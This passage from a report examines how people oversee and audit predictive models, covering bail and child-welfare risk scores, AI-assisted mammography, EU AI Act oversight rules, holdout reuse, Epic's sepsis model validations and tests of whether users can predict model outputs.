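The way a system presents its output also affects what judges do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone may expect less blame for a later crime if the algorithm also favoured release. If so, some judges may follow recommendations they disagree with.

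Elections seem to work in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. One suggestion for protecting radiologists from automation bias was to make them feel accountable. At least in this form, accountability changed how often judges followed the algorithm without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

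### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

The strongest field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a model that malfunctioned. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The score reflects the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

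A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

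Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among calls that should have triggered the supervisor rule, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But they did not follow it blindly. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at discounting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, they investigated 66% of all calls that appeared to trigger the supervisor rule, but 57% of those that appeared to trigger it only because of the fault.

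The county learns whether a family needs help only if it investigates, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also faced the selective-labels problem. They mainly judged decisions against the correct score, which they could calculate for every call. But the correct score is itself only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it could still be wrong. They then looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had good reason to investigate the calls with scores that were too low, but it can't show whether they were right about the calls they turned away.

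Staff had two advantages that many users of predictive models lack. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

It is also unclear whether anyone noticed that particular scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the scores and just read the records would also have investigated more of the underrated families, because the records showed that those families were at risk. The staff evidently made up for many errors without discovering the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have found it if the tool had displayed a summary of the facts behind each score, but the staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

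### Changing how many people read a scan

Organisations can also use a model to decide how much human attention each case gets. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, so any large difference in results should be due to the screening method. In one group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The other group had standard double reading without AI.

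Screening has missing outcomes too, because doctors run further tests only on women whose mammograms look suspicious. A missed cancer may come to light later, and the trial used such cases to compare the two methods. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Slow-growing cancers may stay hidden for longer, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups.

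The final results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). "Noninferior" means that the AI group did not do worse by more than a margin set for the trial. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, from ecancer, reports this as a 12% reduction, but the counts were roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

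There is stronger evidence that the AI group's screening found more cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives two earlier results from the trial, a 29% increase in cancers detected and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so the rate of interval cancers is an important check on whether more detections are an improvement. Standard screening caught 73.8% of cancers, and screening with AI caught significantly more. epocrates reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

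These results are much more encouraging than those of Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately gave radiologists some wrong suggestions. MASAI instead measured how a real system affected ordinary screening. Radiologists may still have followed some of the system's mistakes, but any resulting harm did not outweigh the benefits.

In MASAI, screening did no worse with far fewer readings by radiologists, so some of their work was unnecessary. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much of the remaining work was necessary. It also doesn't show how often the radiologists were right when they disagreed with the AI.

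### What European law asks of overseers

Some laws require a person to oversee a model whether or not this makes its predictions more accurate. The best known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

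The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They also need the power to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system. How far each requirement applies depends on the system and its risks. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

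None of this is binding yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

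Article 14 requires that overseers understand the system but doesn't prescribe a test of whether they do. A developer could supply a manual and a training course without anybody checking whether the overseers can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. Allegheny County's staff had experience, access to the records and the power to disagree with the score, which is much of what Article 14 requires, but they don't seem to have detected the fault.

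### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies do harm, because a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the damage by pointing to the employee who reviews its output.

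*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". It compares the phrase's use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. People who give feedback to a model that is still learning are part of a real loop, but when a clerk approves the output of a finished model, information usually flows only one way. The phrase then makes the system sound safe, even though it doesn't specify what the clerk can see or change.

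Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation may therefore avoid those rules by adding a person to the process, even if that person approves every decision.

The study of bail judges supports Green's main claim. Those judges had legal authority, training in the scoring system and information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them still made its decisions worse. But Wilson and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say, citing Green, that no empirical evidence shows that oversight improves decisions. Forecasts at three of the four companies improved on average, a tenth of the judges outperformed the algorithm, and staff in Allegheny County made up for some of their tool's errors. However, none of these studies tested a legal requirement for oversight, so they show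 that useful oversight is possible but not that a law can produce it.

The rules can be justified even if people are less accurate than the model on average, because oversight can protect against a failure that affects many cases at once, such as the zeros in Allegheny County's scores. The drawback is that people make decisions less accurate when the model is working normally. In the bail court, that meant 2.4 extra cases of misconduct for every 100 defendants released, which is a lot to accept if a court could detect faults in other ways, such as by regularly recalculating a sample of scores.

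Organisations may be able to comply with Article 14 with a smaller loss than this. It requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but not that they reconsider every case. An agency could require a written reason for each override, or a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County did for its highest scores. That would discourage small adjustments while leaving staff free to act when something was clearly wrong. If the procedure becomes too burdensome, though, staff will be formally allowed to override outputs but unable to do so in practice.

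The rules also address part of the complaint about humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. Article 14 is fairly specific about the overseers' knowledge and powers, so an organisation would find it harder to comply by adding a clerk who approves everything. It is much less specific about the effect of the overseers' interventions. A noticeable effect would not be enough, because the bail judges' overrides had a clear effect that was usually bad.

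Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This seems reasonable, but because of selective labels, an agency can't do it just by counting how many overrides turned out well. It would do better to assign cases to staff at random during a trial period, keep the model's original recommendations, and compare outcomes at equal rates of release or investigation. Many agencies already have several people doing the same job, so the main extra work would be keeping the records.

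## Audits: checking models and their users on fresh data

Green recommends that agencies test their form of oversight before adopting an algorithm. They should also test the algorithm on their own cases, because the developer's score on held-out data doesn't measure the effect of edits that staff make later or accuracy on patients unlike those in the data. Few of the systems that Lu and colleagues surveyed supported validation.

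### How useless edits can look like improvements

Suppose a readmission model is right about 80% of patients. An analyst tries 20 edits, none of which changes its true accuracy, and scores each version on the same 500 held-out patients. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the best-scoring version will look about 3.3 percentage points more accurate than it is. The analyst therefore reports an accuracy of 83.3% for a model that will be right 80% of the time when the nurses use it.

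Most edits change only a few predictions, so the versions make many of the same errors and their scores differ less by chance. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best version's score is only about 1.1 points too high. A larger test set also helps, but slowly. If the versions' errors were independent, the hospital would need 2,000 patients to halve the exaggeration.

An analyst who builds each edit on the results of earlier ones can do more damage. Imagine 100 rules that predict a yes-or-no outcome no better than a coin toss. The best of them will look about 56% accurate on the 500 patients. If the analyst reverses every rule that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote, the majority will be right about 64% of the time on the same patients. Each rule has a small advantage on these patients by luck, and voting combines the advantages. On new patients, the vote will be right half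 the time. Even an honest analyst does something similar by keeping whatever edits raise the score.

### Keeping some cases out of reach

The simplest remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until the editing is over. The hospital sets aside its most recent patients and gives their outcomes to someone who isn't editing the model. The analyst experiments on the other patients and chooses one version. The person holding the outcomes then scores that version and the original once on the patients who were set aside.

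Only the patients on whom the two versions disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 500 patients, with the edited version right on 26 and the original right on 14. The edited version is 2.4 percentage points more accurate, but two equally good versions would split the 40 at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. If the analyst then tries more edits, those patients no longer count as fresh data, and the hospital has to wait for new ones.

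The hospital should also keep a log of every edit, recording who made it, why they expected it to help, and how the score changed. The log must include abandoned edits, because a statistician can't work out how much of the winner's lead could be luck without knowing that there were 20 attempts. If people write down their reasons before seeing the score, the hospital can later check whether edits based on local knowledge did better than edits prompted by a single mistake.

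Waiting for new patients can be slow. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to use one held-out set many times instead. The analyst sees the training data but not the held-out data. To test an edit, the analyst submits the edited model to a program called Thresholdout, which calculates the model's accuracy on both sets.

1. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the model is not obviously overfitting.
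2. If they differ by more, the program adds random noise to the held-out figure, returns it, and deducts one from a budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison in the first step, which limits how much any one held-out patient can affect the answers. This makes it hard to fit a model to those patients' quirks. Dwork and colleagues prove that replacing one patient changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/σn), where B is the budget, σ the scale of the noise and n the number of held-out patients. With a budget of 10 and noise of about 2 percentage points (σ = 0.02), the factor is 1.02 for 50,000 patients, so one patient barely affects the answers. For 500 patients it is 7.4, which gives almost no protection. The method therefore suits a national insurer better than a single hospital.

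*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a program that returns only yes or no, which gives the analyst less information to overfit to. A hospital could similarly have the person who holds the outcomes tell the analyst only whether an edit beat the original by an agreed margin. This informal version would have no mathematical guarantee, but it would be better than showing the analyst every score.

### Patterns that people see in charts

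People can also overfit by looking at charts, and they rarely count how many comparisons they make. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this misleads them. In the study, 28 university students used an interactive charting tool and had up to 15 minutes to find reliable facts in a dataset. The data described invented shoppers or sleepers, so the researchers knew which patterns were real.

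Over 60% of what the students reported was false, nearly always because they reported a pattern that didn't exist. Students reported an average of 4.25 patterns each, of which 3.25 were false. When they reported that there was no pattern, they were almost always right.

The exact percentage is a poor guide to real data. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which make 66 pairs, and only 6 of those pairs were related. A student who called random pairs related would have been wrong 91% of the time. People might do better with hospital records, where many facts are related. *Odds and insights* (Sarma et al., 2024) mentions another study, with more specific tasks, in which the corresponding figure was about 20%.

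Zgraggen and colleagues then turned the students' claims into statistical tests. On the data the students had already seen, 11% of the patterns that passed were false, about twice the intended rate. Testing on new data brought this down to about 5%. Correcting the tests on the original data for every comparison the students had made, including those they hadn't thought worth reporting, had the same effect. Each student made about 22 unreported comparisons, on top of the 5 or 6 they reported. Someone who makes 28 comparisons and finds one pattern needs a p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if nothing real is there) below about 0.002, instead of the usual 0.05.

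The researchers found the unreported comparisons by watching recordings with each student and tracking their eye movements, which no hospital will do. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) proposes building the correction into the charting software. The software could give users a limited allowance for false discoveries and deduct from it for each comparison, but it would have to infer what users were comparing. Better charts may also help. In an online experiment, Sarma and colleagues found that some ways of displaying uncertainty reduced false discoveries, though people still did worse than a standard statistical correction.

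### Retesting a pattern on parts of the data

*Visual Model Validation via Inline Replication* (Gotz, Price and Chen, 2016) describes software that checks every chart as the user draws it. The software randomly splits the records behind the chart into equal parts, called folds, and calculates the charted figure separately for each. It then averages the results or takes a majority vote, and draws the usual chart. The user can open up any mark on the chart to see how much the results differ between folds. In one example, three groups of intensive-care patients seemed to have similar proportions of women, but the proportion was unstable across folds in a group of about 100 patients and steady in one of about 10,000.

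They tested the method on the records of 2,899 patients by checking whether each of 381 types of medical event, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, was associated with the patients' outcomes.

| Number of folds | Significant in most folds | Significant in every fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 50 | 43 |
| 5 | 24 | 15 |

Gotz and colleagues intended this reduction to remove false findings, but it probably removed many more real findings than false ones. If none of the 381 event types were related to the outcome, chance would produce about 19 significant results, so most of the 144 were probably real associations. With five folds, each test has only about 580 patients. An association with an 85% chance of passing a single test on all the patients has about a 12% chance of passing in most of the five folds. One stricter test on all the patients, with the same risk of a false finding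 as the five-fold rule, would detect it about 40% of the time.

Showing people how much results vary across folds therefore seems more useful than taking a majority vote across them. Neither replaces new data because, as Gotz and colleagues point out, if the original records are a biased sample, every fold will have the same bias.

### A sepsis model that did worse in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

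The researchers measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63.

Wong, Otles and colleagues studied 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also counted how often doctors could have learned something new from an alert. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is one for every 38 patients flagged.

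Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels; overfitting wasn't the main explanation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting treatment that a doctor had already started. A test on held-out data with the same labels would not have revealed this. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

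Epic disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An inaccurate model can still help if it prompts staff to check on patients, but an association can't show that the model caused the reduction.

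### Later studies and a new version

The original model's results varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan supported Singh's explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it.

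Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score in each one that would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

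| Health system | AUC | Score that flags 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one in all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which summarizes these results reasonably well, but a hospital could not have told from that range whether its own result would be closer to Michigan's or MetroHealth's. It also couldn't have borrowed another hospital's threshold, since Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold of 37 than it did with 14.

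The last column matters because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases.

In these figures, a patient counts as correctly flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold. But a nurse responding to an alert wants to know whether sepsis is coming soon. Of the individual scores that passed the threshold, only 2% to 4% came within four hours before sepsis. The June 2026 preprint found a similar gap for the new version, which had an AUC of 0.86 when measured by patient and 0.62 when measured by prediction. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for several hours, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

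Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How to validate a model locally

A hospital should begin with a recent, consecutive sample of its own patients, including those for whom the model produced no score. The number of patients with the outcome limits how precise the results can be. With 100 sepsis cases, an estimate that the model catches 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At the four health systems' sepsis rate of 3.3%, the hospital would need about 3,000 visits to find 100 cases.

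Next, the hospital has to define the outcome before looking at any scores, and the definition should depend as little as possible on what staff did. This is difficult for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a standard definition that requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. It leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert that prompts those orders can cause a doubtful case to be counted as sepsis. The researchers checked that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new model came into use. A hospital could also ask doctors to review a sample of charts without seeing the scores.

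The hospital can then measure discrimination, or how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The AUC summarises this across all thresholds, but staff will use only one. At that threshold, the hospital needs to know how many cases the model catches, how many alerts are false, and how many alerts a nurse would receive per shift. It should use only scores from before the outcome, then repeat the analysis with only scores from before anyone suspected the outcome. When Wong, Currey and colleagues did this, the new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

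Calibration needs a separate check because a model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose a readmission model gives 200 patients a risk of about 25%, but only 30 of them, or 15%, return. A hospital that used these probabilities to plan nurse hiring would hire too many. The hospital can correct the probabilities by replacing each score with the share of patients in that score range who returned, then check the corrected probabilities on later patients. If the correction keeps the patients in the same order, the AUC won't change.

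The hospital should repeat these measurements for different groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' different sepsis rates. However, they compared AUCs, and two groups with the same AUC can still have different shares of missed cases at the same threshold. The hospital should also check clinical groups, such as cancer patients or people who develop sepsis on a ward instead of in the emergency department. A small hospital may have only ten cases in a group, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so it would need to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

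Finally, the hospital has to watch for drift, meaning changes in the model's accuracy over time. Drift can happen because of a new diagnosis code, a different mix of patients, or nurses preventing the outcomes the model predicts. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have returned to hospital but phone calls from nurses keep ten of them at home, the model will appear to be right about only 30. If the nurses can't call every flagged patient, the hospital could choose whom to call at random and measure accuracy on the others. It should also expect false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

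### What users can do without seeing inside the model

A hospital can run all of these checks without access to the model's formula. It needs only the scores, when the software produced them, and what happened to the patients. The Michigan researchers could therefore test Epic's proprietary model without its code. Hospitals can also choose their own threshold, correct the probabilities, limit repeated alerts or switch the model off.

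Before relying on a new model, a hospital can run it silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that the scores can't influence treatment or the recorded outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model this way, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Silent testing is easier before a hospital's first model goes live.

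Finding out why a model fails is harder than finding out that it fails. The Michigan team could explain the poor results partly because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. A hospital should therefore ask for the outcome definition and a list of inputs before it buys a model. It should also ask for notice of every update, because a validation of one version may not apply to the next.

Many hospitals don't have the staff for these audits, and a small hospital may have nobody with the time or training. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them internally. The published audits of Epic's model come largely from universities and large health systems, which employ people who can extract and analyse records.

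In the 2026 study, each health system analysed its own patients, and the researchers combined the results without moving patient data between sites. Hospitals could share the work of audits in a similar way, with a university or a group of hospitals writing the analysis once and smaller hospitals running it on their own records. Each smaller hospital would still need someone to extract the data and a clinician to check that the outcome definition makes sense there, but it wouldn't need its own team of statisticians.

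## Tests that ask people to predict the model

A local audit can show a hospital that its readmission model misses patients with recent stays at other hospitals. A nurse who overrides the model's scores also needs to know this, and to understand roughly how the model produces its scores. The hospital can test her understanding by asking her to predict what the model will do. Her answers are easy to mark because the hospital can compare them with the model's actual output.

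### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but test designers can avoid most of the argument by asking what someone who understands a model can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves, takes this approach from Speith and colleagues. By their definition, a person understands something if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. These range from recognising what a piece of information means to designing the thing oneself, with judging whether an output is reasonable and predicting, changing and explaining outputs in between.

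Different jobs need different abilities. A clerk who works through the call list only has to recognise that a higher score means a higher risk. A nurse who overrides scores has to predict and judge them, and a statistician who repairs the model has to be able to redesign part of it.

Four tests cover most of what the nurse needs. The earlier points score gives two points for each recent admission, three for heart failure and one for living alone, and flags patients who reach five.

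| Test | Question for the nurse | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A patient has heart failure, lives alone and has no recent admissions. Does the model flag her? | No, she scores 4 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Would the model flag her if she had one recent admission? | Yes, she would score 6 |
| Naming the features | Which of these affect the score: age, heart failure, living alone? | Heart failure and living alone |
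| Predicting errors | Which of these patients has the model probably scored too low? | The one with two recent stays at another hospital |

In a harder version of counterfactual simulation, the nurse has to find a change that would alter the output. Here she could add an admission, but making the patient older would not affect the output.

### How realistic a test should be

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, which Baer, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in a real task, such as deciding which patients to call. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that stands in for the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. For example, a program might hide the facts that an explanation marks as important and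 check whether the model's prediction changes.

Most prediction tests belong to the middle level. They are cheaper to run than watching nurses at work for months, and they can separate understanding from other things that affect decisions, such as workload. But a nurse who can predict the model's output won't necessarily make better decisions with it.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, cite an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involve people. They reviewed 97 studies that did, and list 25 of them as measuring understanding objectively, by forward simulation or similar tests. Explanations had mixed effects on these measures.

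### Designing a fair test

Suppose the hospital buys a readmission model that is too complex to read, along with software that lists the facts behind each score. The hospital wants to know whether the lists help nurses predict the model's scores.

The test needs a baseline, because nurses can often predict the model's output without any explanation. They know that very sick patients tend to come back, and the model's predictions follow the same pattern. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* by Hase and Bansal (2020), participants predicted a model's outputs correctly 63% of the time for film reviews and 71% of the time for records of people's incomes before they saw any explanations. If the hospital's nurses score 75% with the explanatory lists, the hospital can't tell how much the lists helped until it knows what the nurses score without them.

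In the training phase that follows, nurses study some past patients along with the model's outputs, and one group also sees the lists. Both groups then predict the model's outputs for new patients, with the real outputs hidden. Both groups should get the same patients, because the outputs are much easier to predict for some patients than for others.

Explanations shown during the test must not reveal the model's output, but many do. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a weighted sum. Hase and Bansal point out that it displays a predicted probability, which lets people read off the output. They add that three earlier studies tested people on the same cases that the explanations were about.

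The hospital can avoid this by showing the lists only in training, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, or by using explanations that help without revealing the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the nurse sees the explanation for the original patient and predicts the output for an altered version of that patient.

The test should also include plenty of patients for whom the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 80% of patients, and a nurse who knows nothing about it is right about 75%. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

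0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

The nurse would score 65% on a test of the model just by predicting what happens to patients. If the model is wrong for half of the test patients, she would score 50%. Hase and Bansal balanced their items this way, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions of each kind. But such a test no longer measures how often she would predict the model correctly on an ordinary day, so the hospital may want to include some ordinary patients as well.

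Participants should have to answer every item. If they can skip the ones they find unclear, an explanation that applies to very few cases can look excellent.

### Scoring the answers

The raw percentage of correct predictions can mislead when the model gives one answer more often than the other. Suppose the model flags 70 of 100 patients, and a nurse predicts that it will flag 70 and is right about 78 of the 100.

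| | Nurse predicts a flag | Nurse predicts no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 59 | 11 |
| Model does not flag | 11 | 19 |

If she had chosen her 70 patients at random, they would agree on a flag for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of patients and on no flag for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. That is 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (0.78 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.48

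Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the model flags 70% of patients, a nurse who predicts a flag for everybody would agree with it 70% of the time and have a kappa of 0. If the hospital picks test patients so that the model flags exactly half, chance agreement is 50% however often the nurse predicts a flag, so the hospital can use the plain percentage of agreement.

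People can score well on a short test by guessing. On 20 items with two possible answers each, someone who guesses has a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 right and a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15. A nurse therefore needs at least 15 right answers to beat guessing at the usual 5% level in a one-sided significance test, which checks only whether she did better than chance. If 50 nurses all guessed, about one would pass.

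The same test fails many people who understand something about the model. A nurse who can predict 70% of the model's outputs has only a 42% chance of getting the 15 out of 20 she needs to pass. With 50 items, she would need 32 and have an 86% chance of passing. A 20-item test may be enough to compare two large groups, but it is too short to certify one nurse.

Predicting errors needs different scoring because errors are usually rare. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and the nurse doubts 15 predictions and is right about 10 of them. She has judged 85 predictions correctly, only 5 more than if she had never doubted the model, yet she has found half of its errors. The hospital should report the share of errors she caught (10 of 20) and the share of her doubts that were right (10 of 15).

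### Early experiments

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

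The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. Each answer counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few features) | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the output) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
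| Prototype (the most similar known example) | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four together | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on the income records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Even these are doubtful, because one in 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error ran from 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also have missed useful effects. Showing students all four explanations together didn't clearly help either, and students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they answered correctly.

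In the second round of the forward test, students had studied the 16 examples twice, so any improvement could have come partly from practice, although Hase and Bansal say it must come from the explanations. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. It probably didn't help much, since three of the five forward scores fell slightly.

One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for predicting what a model will do after a change. A model rated a film review positive, and the Anchor explanation listed the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that rating. The edited review had "teary" instead, and the model rated it negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so students could not tell from it what the model would do without the word. To predict the effect of a change, a person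 needs to know which facts the output depends on, as well as which are enough to produce it.

Colin and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations that score well on computed measures also help people more. According to Baer and colleagues, participants studied images overlaid with maps of the regions that influenced a model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. How accurately the maps reflected the model, by those measures, had no clear link to how well people predicted it. On some sets of images, people made worse predictions when the maps were more accurate. The maps came from different methods and also differed in complexity, which may be why.

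### Explanations that are partly wrong

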